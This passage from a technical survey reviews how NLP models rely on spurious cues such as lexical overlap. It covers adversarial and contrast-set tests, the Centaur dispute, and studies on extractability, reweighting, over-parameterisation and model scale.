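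Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber made this argument in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), using artificial datasets of this kind. They also found real cases in SNLI, where a hypothesis-only model solved 15% of the Hard items once they gave it some trivial patterns from the premise.

### Adding a sentence or changing a word

Researchers can also leave the original item intact and add something irrelevant to it. Jia and Liang (2017) did this in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* with SQuAD, a set of over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Every answer in SQuAD is a stretch of text from the paragraph. They suspected that models answer by taking a name or number from a sentence that resembles the question.

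One way to test whether a model relies on shared words is to add to the end of the paragraph a sentence that shares words with the question but doesn't answer it. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", a program first replaces some words with antonyms or similar names, turning "ABC" into "NBC" and "domestic" into "foreign". It then picks a false answer of roughly the right type, here "Central Park", and combines it with the altered question to form the statement, "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Finally, crowd workers correct the grammar and discard any sentence that conflicts with the right answer.

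When Jia and Liang tested 16 published models with added sentences, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit when the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. Part of this drop comes from the procedure, which tried up to five added sentences per question and kept the one that lowered the model's score most. People also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, since someone answering five versions of a question has five chances to make a mistake. With one randomly chosen sentence, people lost only 3.4 points, while the models still averaged about 47.

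The wrong answers are better evidence of reliance on the cue than the scores are. When a model's answer changed from right to wrong, the new answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. For people the figure was 27.3%, so most of their errors had nothing to do with the added sentence. The models also did better on short questions. This is what one would expect if they relied on word overlap, because changing one word of a short question leaves few words for the added sentence to share with it.

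A drop in score doesn't distinguish reliance on overlap from a more general fragility. In a variant of their test, Jia and Liang added ten common English words chosen by a search program, without deliberately including any from the question. The average score of four models still fell from 75.7 to 46.1, so some of the damage must come from general fragility.

As with HANS, training on the altered items can make the problem look solved when it isn't. Jia and Liang retrained one model on paragraphs with a sentence added at the end, and its score on such paragraphs rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the added sentence to the start and used different false answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, hardly better than the original model's 34.3. It had probably learned to skip the last sentence and to reject the particular false answers it had seen.

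Unlike the added sentence, the edits in a *contrast set* change the right answer. Someone who knows the task well makes a small edit to each item, keeping most of the wording and so most of the cues. For the SNLI pair in which a man inspects a uniform and the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping", one could change "inspects" to "dreams about". A model that relies on "sleeping" will give both versions the same label. Gardner and colleagues proposed the method in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) and had experts edit test items from ten datasets. Models did worse on the edited items than on the originals, by up to 25%. Because the edits start from real test items, the results are better evidence than HANS results of how a model handles the kind of text it was trained on. But they are weaker evidence of why it fails, since an expert may change any number of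 things and no single cue need be responsible.

Edits of this sort can also show that a model does not rely on the cue. In *Partial-Input Baselines Show That NLI Models Can Ignore Context, but They Don't* (2022), Srikanth and Rudinger wrote 600 items with altered premises to test whether RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, could depart from the answer that the hypothesis alone suggests. They found that it could, even after training on datasets full of hypothesis cues. This is consistent with the full models' scores on the Hard items of SNLI.

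### Scrambling the words

In all of these tests, the altered item still has a right answer. Researchers can also make the input meaningless and check whether the model still gives the same answer. In *UnNatural Language Inference* (2021), Sinha, Parthasarathi, Pineau and Williams shuffled the words within the sentences of NLI items and tested models trained on normal text on them. The models mostly kept the labels they had given to the intact sentences, whereas people struggle with shuffled sentences.

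This suggests that the models made little use of word order on these items, but it is weak evidence that they can't use it, because many of the items can be answered without it. Anyone who reads "uniform man a inspects the" and "sleeping the is man" can guess that the answer is "contradiction". An NLI model has to choose one of three labels, none of which means that the input is nonsense, so the label that suits the words is a sensible choice. The more serious failures are on items where order decides the answer, such as the swapped subjects and objects in HANS.

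### A recent case: Centaur

A dispute that began in 2025 shows how these tests work on a much larger model, and how hard the results can be to interpret. It concerns Centaur, a version of the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 70B that was fine-tuned on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts contain over ten million decisions by human participants. Centaur is trained to predict what a participant will choose next, so the right answer is whatever the person chose, even if it was a mistake. It predicted choices better than models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments, and its makers presented it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind.

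In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) suspected that Centaur was using statistical cues instead of the task description. They took the four tasks on which Centaur predicts people best and altered the input in three ways. In one task, participants learn which trees grow best in two gardens. The normal input has an instruction that explains this, followed by a record of how leafy each tree was, which key the person pressed, and how many points they got.

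- **No instruction:** they deleted the instruction and kept the record.
- **Misleading instruction:** they replaced it with an order always to output "J" after the symbol that precedes each choice.
- **Choices only:** they deleted everything except the sequence of keys pressed.

Liu and Ding scored each version by the probability that Centaur gave to the participants' actual choices. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks when it was given no instruction or a misleading one, and on two of the four when it was given only the choices. They conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial cues in the data.

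The evidence from the first two alterations is weaker than it looks. Without the instruction, the record still describes every tree and gives the points each choice earned, which is enough to work out what the participant was trying to do. Liu and Ding raise this objection to an earlier study that had removed only part of the instruction, and they added the misleading instruction partly to meet it. But as *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) points out in its review of these tests, a misleading instruction removes no information. Centaur was trained to predict what people do, not to follow instructions. If the record shows participants pressing other keys as well as "J", they were evidently not following the instruction, and a good predictor should disregard it. The result shows that Centaur is poor at following instructions, but not whether it uses them when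 they fit the record.

The choices-only version is stronger evidence because its input contains nothing about the task. Centaur can only have used patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last choice or to alternate. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, a preprint by Xie and Zhu, similarly concludes that much of Centaur's advantage over the psychologists' models comes from the history of choices. Centaur beat those models even when the input omitted the task, but on other tasks it did worse than them when Xie and Zhu removed the history.

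Whether this makes the cue spurious depends on what Centaur is for. People tend to repeat themselves, so their past choices help predict the next key press. But those choices are poor evidence of how people think through a task, because the same pattern of repetition could appear in many tasks that require different thinking.

Centaur does make some use of the task, since in every comparison it predicted people's choices significantly better from the full input than from any of the altered versions. It also hasn't simply memorised its training data, although Liu and Ding call the problem "overfitting". As Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* notes, Centaur's makers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing, and it predicted their choices well too. But this success can't rule out reliance on a cue if the new participants also tend to repeat themselves. (The article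 says that the misleading instruction was to choose "option A", but it was to output "J". The article also says that Centaur went on choosing the correct answers, but Liu and Ding compared its answers with people's choices, not with correct answers.) Centaur's makers had not replied to Live Science's questions by publication. Chris Burr, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute who took no part in either study, told Live Science that four tasks were too few to refute the wider programme, but enough to "shift the burden of proof".

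Other researchers have tested Centaur without deleting anything. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of the structure of the two-step task, a standard experiment on learning from rewards. Some of these models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, with no training on such choices. If quite different systems can fit the same behaviour, a good fit doesn't reveal which mechanism produced it. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) used a card-sorting test that was not in Centaur's training data, in which people have to notice when the sorting rule changes. A model designed for that test predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. When Centaur took the test itself, it was less accurate than people and more often stuck to old rules after they had stopped working. One might expect this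 from a model that relies too heavily on past choices, though a single unfamiliar task can't rule out other causes.

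## Why does training favour the cue, and does over-parameterisation make it worse?

A model fine-tuned on MultiNLI could fit its training data by comparing the two sentences. BERT probably had much of the grammar it needed for that, but it still relied on lexical overlap on HANS. Part of the reason is that training changes the parameters in whatever direction lowers the error most at that moment, and early on a cue often lowers it more than the core feature does.

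Training measures error with a loss, usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label. On the 40 "nobody" items in the invented dataset, a model that starts by giving each label a probability of a third has an average loss of 1.10. If it then learns only how often each label goes with "nobody" (0.90 for contradiction, 0.075 for neutral, 0.025 for entailment), its average loss falls to 0.38. The model can therefore remove about two thirds of its loss on these items by using a single word, without comparing the sentences.

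After that, the counterexamples do little to weaken the cue. With this kind of loss, each item pushes the model's parameters in proportion to the gap between the predicted probability and the right answer. The 36 contradictions each push towards "contradiction" with a strength of 0.1, and the four counterexamples each push away from it with a strength of 0.9. Both sides add up to 3.6, so they cancel and the link between the cue and the label stops changing. Only a feature that separates the four from the 36 can lower the loss further. If a word has no counterexamples, there is no such pressure to learn another feature.

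### How easily a model can read each feature

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) proposes that two quantities predict whether a fine-tuned model will use the cue or the core feature. The first is extractability, which is how easily a classifier can learn to detect each feature from the pre-trained model's representation, the list of numbers that encodes a text. The second is the share of training items that are counterexamples, meaning that they contain the cue without the core feature.

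They measured extractability by minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's labels to someone who has the representations. To compute it, they trained a classifier on successively larger blocks of data and added up the bits needed to correct its mistakes along the way. A feature that the classifier learns quickly needs few bits. This measure is better than final accuracy here because a classifier can reach high accuracy on two features but need far more examples to learn one of them.

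Their cleanest test used sequences of ten numbers and a small network with no pre-training. The cue was always the presence of the number 2, while the core feature varied between experiments. In the easiest version, the core feature was the presence of the number 1, which took about 300 bits, roughly the same as the cue. In the hardest, it was whether the first number equalled the last, which took about 398,000 bits.

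In the easy version, the network made no errors on counterexamples once they made up 0.1% of the training data (200 of 200,000 items). In the hard version, it kept using the cue even when counterexamples made up a large part of the data. The core feature predicted the label perfectly in both versions, so the difference came from how hard that feature was to detect.

Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned real language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 generated datasets that each paired a grammatical rule with a cue. In one pairing, the rule was that the subject must agree with its verb, and the cue was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" follows the rule and contains the cue, while "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" contains the cue but breaks the rule.

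The easier the rule was to extract relative to the cue, the smaller the share of counterexamples a model needed in its training data to get almost everything right. Across datasets, the rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2 (−1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). Where the rule was easier to extract than the cue, models tended to follow the rule even if the training data contained no counterexamples.

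This offers an explanation for BERT's behaviour on HANS. Other researchers had recovered who does what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy, but that information may have been harder to extract than word overlap. However, Lovering and colleagues did not measure those two features in NLI, and they say that their correlations do not establish cause. Doing so would require making a feature easier to extract, changing nothing else, and checking whether the model then used it more. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) found, as its title indicates, the same kind of preference in training on rewards.

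### How much text it takes to prefer grammar

If extractability matters this much, pre-training should change which features a model prefers, because the model's representation comes from pre-training. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Learning Which Features Matter* by pre-training twelve versions of RoBERTa from scratch on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words. They compared these models with the published RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was trained on about 30 billion words.

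They fine-tuned each model on sentences that either of two rules could classify correctly. In one task, every sentence labelled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contained the word "the", as in "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase." Sentences labelled 0 had neither feature. In the test sentences, the two features no longer appeared together, so a model's answers showed which rule it had learned. The 20 tasks paired each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features.

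The scores run from 1, for a model that always follows the grammatical rule, to −1, for one that always follows the surface rule. As a control, Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned the models on each feature alone and discarded the results of models that couldn't learn it.

Most models passed the controls, including many with little pre-training, so they could represent the grammatical features. But they didn't use those features when a surface feature was enough. All the models pre-trained on up to 1 billion words favoured the surface rule overall. Only RoBERTa-base favoured the grammatical rule with any consistency, and it still followed the surface rule much of the time.

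Warstadt and colleagues also replaced a small share of the training sentences with counterexamples. Models pre-trained on 1 billion words switched to the grammatical rule when 0.1% to 0.3% of the sentences were counterexamples. Those pre-trained on 10 million or 100 million words needed 0.3% to 1%, and those pre-trained on 1 million words never fully switched. More pre-training data reduced the amount of contrary evidence a model needed, much as one would expect from the results on extractability.

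One of the five surface features was a purely lexical cue, the presence of "the". RoBERTa-base usually classified sentences by grammar instead, even though the cue matched the labels perfectly in training. It relied much more readily on capitalisation, sorting sentences by whether they were in title case. Hardly any of the models relied on sentence length. A general claim that a model "prefers surface features" therefore leaves out a good deal of variation between features.

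The figure of 30 billion words needs some care because no model was trained on an amount between 1 billion and 30 billion words, and RoBERTa-base also saw different kinds of text from the others. The grammatical features were also simple. As Warstadt and colleagues point out, the core feature in NLI combines grammar with word meaning and knowledge of the world, and a preference for it may well need more text than a preference for verb endings. Developers now pre-train on far more than 30 billion words, but that alone does not show where the threshold for NLI lies.

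### Word overlap after a few dozen examples

The preference for lexical overlap might come from pre-training or from fine-tuning. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, tried to separate the two by testing BERT on NLI before any fine-tuning. They put the premise and hypothesis on either side of a gap and let BERT fill it with "yes", "maybe" or "no". They then fine-tuned it on small samples of MultiNLI and tested it on HANS, where the hypothesis contains only words from the premise.

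| Training examples | Entailed HANS items (% correct) | Non-entailed HANS items (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 57.5 | 53.1 |
| 16 | 73.2 | 34.4 |
| 32 | 98.3 | 3.3 |
| 512 | 100.0 | 0.1 |

With no training examples, BERT showed hardly any preference for either answer. After 32 examples, it answered "entailment" to nearly everything. Rajaee and colleagues conclude that the bias does not come from pre-training.

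The change is strikingly fast, but the evidence does not fully support the conclusion. Without fine-tuning, BERT scored only 42.0% on ordinary MultiNLI items, not much better than guessing among three labels. A model that can barely do the task has no consistent method for it, so the absence of bias at that stage is not very informative. The associations in the fine-tuning data clearly matter, but pre-training may still affect which feature BERT learns to use from those 32 examples, because it determines how easily BERT can extract each one.

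The sample probably contained few direct examples of the rule, either. Complete overlap is so rare in MultiNLI that a random sample of a few dozen pairs will often contain none. BERT seems to have learned a looser association between shared words and entailment and applied it to complete overlap.

Rajaee and colleagues found such a graded connection in fully fine-tuned models. They trained BERT on all of MultiNLI, tested it on SNLI, and sorted the items by the share of words in the hypothesis that also appear in the premise. Some of their results are below.

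| Words shared with the premise | Entailed items (% correct) | Non-entailed items (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| all | 99.7 | 13.3 |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 |
| above 0% but under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 |
| none | 61.6 | 95.2 |

The drastic failure on non-entailed items occurs only when the overlap is complete. As overlap decreases, BERT increasingly misses entailments instead, which Rajaee and colleagues call the reverse bias. Some of these misses may not come from a cue, since an entailment with no shared words ("A couple sits in the grass" and "People are outside") takes more knowledge to recognise. RoBERTa showed the same pattern but missed fewer of these entailments.

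Rajaee and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on small samples balanced across levels of overlap. With 64 examples, accuracy on the non-entailed HANS items was 35.1%, compared with 1.1% for an ordinary sample. With 16, it was 9.3%, worse than the 34.4% for an ordinary sample. The results varied so much between samples that balancing looks like a partial and unreliable remedy at this scale.

### Groups, weights and larger models

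None of this requires over-parameterisation. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue separately that extra parameters make the problem worse, because they let a model rely on the cue and memorise the exceptions. They worked with images and artificial data.

They divide the items into groups by label and cue. In the invented NLI dataset, for instance, the 36 contradictions with "nobody" are one group and the single entailment with "nobody" is another. Worst-group error is the error rate on the group where the model does worst:

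worst-group error = max over groups *g* of (share of items in *g* that the model gets wrong)

A low average error can hide a high worst-group error if that group is small. To counter this, one can give more weight to rare groups in training. Sagawa and colleagues minimise the average of

loss(item) / p̂(g)

where p̂(g) is the share of training items in the item's group. Each group then has the same total weight. The lone entailment with "nobody" would count for as much as all 299 entailments without it. The method requires someone to have identified the cue and marked it on the training items.

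One of their image tasks was to classify whether a person's hair is blond in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Blond hair is correlated with being a woman in this data, and blond men are the smallest group. The other task was to classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds in a dataset called Waterbirds. Its makers pasted pictures of birds onto backgrounds so that waterbirds mostly appear over water, and waterbirds over land are the smallest group. This table gives the worst-group test errors in per cent, with the artificial dataset in the last row.

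| Dataset | Unweighted, any size | Reweighted, best small model | Reweighted, large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | over 50 | 25.6 | over 60 |
| Waterbirds | about 44 | 26.6 | 42.4 at best |
| Artificial data | over 48 | 28.5 | about 55 |

"Large" here means large enough to fit every training item. With reweighting, the best small model had a far lower worst-group error than the large ones, but a higher average error. The small CelebA model misclassified 12.4% of the worst group, blond men, in training and 25.6% in testing, so what it had learned about them carried over reasonably well. The large models made no mistakes on blond men in training but got most of them wrong in testing, because they had memorised the training pictures without learning much that applied to new ones.

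In the column for unweighted training, worst-group error was already high at every model size, and larger models did not do worse. Over-parameterisation cancelled the benefit of reweighting, so the large reweighted models had about the same worst-group error as they would have had with unweighted training, or somewhat higher.

### Counting what has to be memorised

A large model can fit the training data by using the core feature and memorising the examples where it fails, or by using the cue and memorising the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that training favours whichever option requires less memorisation.

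Sagawa and colleagues' artificial data shows how this can favour the cue. The training set has 3,000 items, each labelled +1 or −1. Each item has 100 core numbers, drawn at random around the label with a variance of 100, and 100 spurious numbers, drawn around the value of the cue with a variance of 1. The cue agrees with the label in 2,700 items and has the opposite sign in the other 300. Sagawa and colleagues do not count the exceptions to each rule, but these settings are enough to calculate them.

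Suppose a rule averages the 100 core numbers and answers with the sign of the average. Averaging divides the variance by 100, so the average has a variance and standard deviation of 1. The rule errs when the average falls more than one standard deviation from its mean in the wrong direction, which happens 15.9% of the time, or for about 476 of 3,000 items.

A rule that averages the spurious numbers instead works with an average whose standard deviation is only 0.1. It would get the cue wrong only if that average were off by ten standard deviations, which practically never happens, so it errs only on the 300 items where the cue disagrees with the label.

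| Training data | Errors of the core rule | Errors of the cue rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2,700 items agree with the cue, 300 do not | 476 | 300 |
| 1,500 agree, 1,500 do not | 476 | 1,500 |

In the skewed data, a model that follows the cue has 176 fewer items to memorise than one that doesn't, but in balanced data it would have over a thousand more. The two models would have the same number to memorise if about 84% of the items agreed with the cue. This fits simulations by Sagawa and colleagues, in which large models had a higher worst-group error than small ones when 90% of the items agreed with the cue, but a lower one when 50% did.

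The same arithmetic shows why reweighting works on small models. A model that can't memorise makes the errors of whichever rule it follows. Without weights, the cue rule has an error of 10% and the core rule 16%, so training favours the cue. When the four groups are weighted equally, the core rule's error is still 16%, but the cue rule's rises to 50% because it gets every example in two of the groups wrong. A large model can remove all these errors by memorising, so the weights no longer matter.

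However, counting errors is only a rough guide. When the variance of the spurious numbers is raised to 100, making them as noisy as the core ones, the cue rule gets about 681 items wrong and the core rule 476. By this count large models should prefer the core feature, but in the simulations small models already had the lower worst-group error at that variance. A real model can mix the two rules, in which case its reliance on the cue changes gradually rather than at a sharp threshold.

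### From memorising to a proof

Sagawa and colleagues formalised this idea with a simpler model. Each item has one core number, one spurious number and *N* numbers that are pure noise. The model multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the total.

When *N* is very large, the noise in one item is almost unrelated to the noise in any other. The model can therefore correct its answer on a single training item, with almost no effect on its other answers, by adding a multiple of that item's noise to its weights. Memorising an item here means making this correction, and each one makes the weights larger.

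Many sets of weights fit all the training items. Ordinary training of such a model, without any penalty on large weights, tends towards the same direction as the smallest set of weights that gets every item right by a fixed margin. The reweighting has no influence on this, since it changes how much each error costs and the final model makes none. If ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, *n* the number of training items, *n*_min the number in which the cue is wrong, and σ² the size of the noise, then

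some model that uses only the cue has ‖w‖² ≤ a + b · *n*_min/σ²

every model that uses only the core feature has ‖w‖² ≥ c · *n*/σ²

for some positive constants a, b and c. The weights needed to follow the cue grow with the number of exceptions. The weights needed to follow the core feature grow with the whole dataset, because the core number is noisy and a fixed share of all items will be misleading. If exceptions are rare enough, the cue gives the smaller weights.

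The full proof also covers models that use both features. Under its conditions, a large enough model will get at least two thirds of the worst group wrong, while a model that has no noise numbers to use for memorising can get less than a quarter wrong. The conditions are severe, since at most one training item in 2,001 may contradict the cue and at least 100 must, which implies a training set of over 200,000 items. The proof shows that over-parameterisation can do this harm, but the experiments are better evidence of how common such exceptions can be before the harm stops.

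Its account of why models favour the cue also does not fit language well. In the artificial data, they favour it because the core feature is noisier than the cue. In NLI, the relation between the sentences determines the correct label, so a model that could judge that relation perfectly would have to memorise only the mislabelled items, which are far fewer than the exceptions to a cue like "nobody".

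Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption need not hold, and suggest that a model might not learn an accurate core rule because the rule is more complex. The work on extractability makes this the more likely explanation for text. A relation that BERT can extract only with difficulty is a noisy feature for the model, even if it is exact for a person.

### Throwing data away

If a large model follows the cue because there are few exceptions, removing items that agree with the cue should help more than upweighting those that don't. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by subsampling. They randomly discarded items from the larger groups until every group was the size of the smallest, then trained without weighting the items.

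It left only 3.4% of the CelebA data and 4.6% of Waterbirds. On CelebA, a large model trained on the remaining data had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small model, trained on the full dataset with weights, had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%. On all three datasets, larger models now did better than smaller ones, both on the worst group and on average.

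In the artificial data, subsampling would leave 150 items in each of four groups. By the same arithmetic, the core rule would get about 95 of the 600 wrong and the cue rule 300, so a model that uses the core feature now has fewer items to memorise. Reweighting does not change how many items each rule gets wrong, which is why two methods that both balance the data can have opposite effects on a large model.

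Like subsampling, a strong penalty on large weights stopped large models from memorising every training item. It also lowered the worst-group error of large reweighted models, although it raised their average error. Among reweighted models, small ones still did best on CelebA and the artificial data, but larger ones now did better on Waterbirds. So the damage depended on letting the models fit the training data completely, not on the number of parameters by itself.

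### Larger models without the weights

Developers usually train language models on the average loss, without group weights, because most of the cues are unlabelled. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, studied this case in several kinds of image model and one language model, BERT. They varied the models' depth and width and trained them until they fitted nearly all the training examples.

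For language they used MultiNLI, where the cue for contradiction was the word "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the hypothesis. The rarest combination of label and cue they identify is entailment with one of these words, which makes up 1,483 of the 205,357 training pairs they used, or 0.7%.

Larger models did no worse on the worst group in any setting, and larger pre-trained models often did better. On MultiNLI, larger pre-trained BERT models had lower worst-group error. On Waterbirds, a pre-trained image network with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers. On two CelebA tasks, size made no clear difference.

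When Pham and colleagues started from random parameters instead, extra size neither helped nor hurt on any dataset, including MultiNLI. This suggests that the improvement came from pre-training a larger model, not from the extra parameters alone. A larger network may learn more useful features from the same pre-training, which would make the core feature easier to extract during fine-tuning. This is a conjecture, since Pham and colleagues did not measure extractability, but it would make their results consistent with those on RoBERTa.

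Pham and colleagues' findings are consistent with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who also saw no harm from size in unweighted training. The two studies differ mainly in emphasis. Worst-group performance can be poor even when size does not make it worse, as a worst-group error of around 50% at every size shows. With BERT on MultiNLI, Pham and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 67.5%, compared with 77.7% in earlier work that trained specifically for the worst group.

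There is little evidence, then, that over-parameterisation itself strengthens spurious associations in language models. The existing evidence comes from images and artificial data, and from training that weights some examples more than others, which is seldom done for language models. The Waterbirds result also comes from a simple classifier on top of a fixed network. The memorisation argument is most plausible for fine-tuning, where a model has far more parameters than examples. It is harder to apply to pre-training, where the text usually contains many times more tokens than the model has parameters, too many to memorise in full.

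### Equal scores, different rules

These explanations all describe tendencies, which may not determine what any particular model learns. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pre-trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of training examples and the random starting values of the small classifier on top.

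All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MultiNLI items, and any two gave the same label to 93.1% of the items on average. Their scores ranged from 5% to 55% on the non-entailed HANS items with lexical overlap, and from 0% to 66% on pairs with subject and object swapped. BERT's 0% on such pairs in the original HANS study is thus at the bottom of a wide range.

Even 66% is a poor score on sentences this simple, but guessing doesn't explain it. The same models got most of the entailed overlap items right, averaging between 83% and 100% on the different types, so those that scored higher on swapped pairs were making at least some use of word order. Results on the MultiNLI test items didn't distinguish these models from the rest.

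D'Amour and colleagues (2020) use the term "underspecification" for cases like this, where the same training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. It arises here because there are few counterexamples. If overlap seldom gives the wrong answer in MultiNLI, using it makes little difference to the training loss, and accidents such as the order of the examples can determine whether a model relies on it.

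McCoy and colleagues think many separate parameter settings probably fit the data about equally well, with nothing in BERT's design to favour one over another. Later work by Juneja and colleagues, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), gives this some support. They sorted the 100 models by whether a path of low loss connects their parameters, and this essentially separated the models that did relatively well on the overlap items of HANS from those that failed on them. Moving gradually from one group to the other would mean passing through settings with a higher loss, which may be why further training on the same data would not easily turn a model that relies on overlap into one that doesn't.

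This variation also complicates comparisons between models. If one fine-tuned model scores 20% on swapped pairs and a larger one scores 50%, the difference could be due to size, or both models' scores could vary over similar ranges from run to run. Showing that size or pre-training reduces reliance on a cue therefore requires several runs of each model, and many early studies had only one.

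## Do pre-training and larger size remove the reliance?

Pre-training and larger size reduce a fine-tuned model's reliance on lexical overlap, and in the best case almost remove it. They help much less when the core feature is harder to learn. When models are given a task through a few examples in a prompt, larger models sometimes rely on lexical overlap more than smaller ones.

### HANS scores rise, PAWS scores barely move

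In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned several models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS. They also fine-tuned the models on Quora Question Pairs, which contains about 364,000 question pairs labelled as paraphrases or not, and tested them on PAWS items made from the same source.

BERT base has 110 million parameters and BERT large has 340 million, and both were pre-trained on 16 gigabytes of text. RoBERTa has the same design but was pre-trained on about 160 gigabytes. Tu and colleagues also trained a BERT base from random parameters. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

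| Model | Pre-training text | MultiNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, random start | none | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT base | 16 GB | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT large | 16 GB | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa base | 160 GB | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa large | 160 GB | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Half the HANS items are labelled "entailment", so a model that always gives that answer scores 50%. BERT without pre-training scored almost exactly 50%, and every increase in size or text raised the score. More text seems to have helped at least as much as more parameters, since RoBERTa base beat BERT base by 11.6 points, while BERT large beat BERT base by 8.9. However, RoBERTa's training also differed from BERT's in other ways, so the extra text may not account for the whole difference.

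PAWS shows no such improvement. All five models scored between 36% and 43%, and BERT base did worse with pre-training than without it.

### Learning from the exceptions

One might think that a model pre-trained on varied text has simply learned not to trust word overlap. Tu and colleagues argue instead that pre-trained models are better at learning from the few counterexamples in the fine-tuning data. They counted 727 non-entailed pairs in MultiNLI in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, or about 0.2% of the training set. (McCoy and colleagues' own count of pairs that contradict the overlap rule was 261.)

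To test this, they removed increasing numbers of non-entailed training pairs, starting with those with the most overlap, and retrained the models. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pre-trained models scored close to chance on HANS, no better than models without pre-training. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause this drop. RoBERTa large did slightly better than the rest.

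The 6.4% is about 25,000 pairs, or roughly a tenth of the non-entailed ones, so this cut removed far more than the 727. It also made high overlap a much better sign of entailment. The experiment shows that the models need counterexamples, if that term includes pairs with high but incomplete overlap. It does not show that the 727 alone produce the improvement. It is still good evidence that pre-training alone doesn't teach these models to ignore overlap.

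The Quora data also contains 247 counterexamples, which are non-paraphrases whose two questions use exactly the same words. Tu and colleagues suspected that PAWS takes more examples to learn. They fine-tuned the models on 11,990 items from each challenge set and tested them on the remaining items. Every model quickly reached 100% on HANS, but accuracy on PAWS rose slowly to only about 90%. HANS sentences come from a few templates and average 9.2 words, while PAWS sentences average 20.7 words and have more complex grammar. A few hundred counterexamples may be enough for a model to learn the kind of pattern in HANS but not the kind in PAWS.

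Longer fine-tuning can also reduce the reliance. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI items levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The loss on the counterexamples took more than 15 passes to approach zero. This fits the idea that a model learns the cue first and the exceptions later.

This is probably why Tu and colleagues, who trained for up to 20 passes, got about 9 points more from BERT base than the original HANS study did. BERT base can still do as badly as it did in 2019. *UNMASK* (2026) reports 52.4% on HANS after ordinary fine-tuning, and 9.5% on the non-entailed overlap items, where the standard deviation is nearly 10 points.

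### Separating the cue from the skill

An overall HANS score combines items on which the cue is right with items on which it is wrong. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, proposed a measure that compares the two:

HEUR = accuracy where the cue is right − accuracy where the cue is wrong

A model that always follows the cue scores 100, and one that ignores it scores about 0. Bandel and colleagues fine-tuned each model six times and took the median. The table shows their results on the lexical-overlap part of HANS after one pass through MultiNLI ("early") and after six ("late"). The "MultiNLI" column gives accuracy on the development set, the ordinary held-out items researchers use to check a model during training.

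| Model | Stage | MultiNLI | Cue right | Cue wrong | HEUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | early | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 93.7 |
| BERT base | late | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 18.5 |
| BERT large | early | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 63.5 |
| BERT large | late | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa base | early | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 89.7 |
| RoBERTa base | late | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 21.2 |
| RoBERTa large | early | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 18.4 |
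| RoBERTa large | late | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 4.2 |

Larger models had lower HEUR scores at the same stage of training, and every model's score fell with longer training. Development-set scores barely reflected these differences. BERT base gained only 0.7 points on ordinary items while its HEUR score fell by 75. A developer who stopped training when the development score levelled off would have kept a model that relied heavily on overlap.

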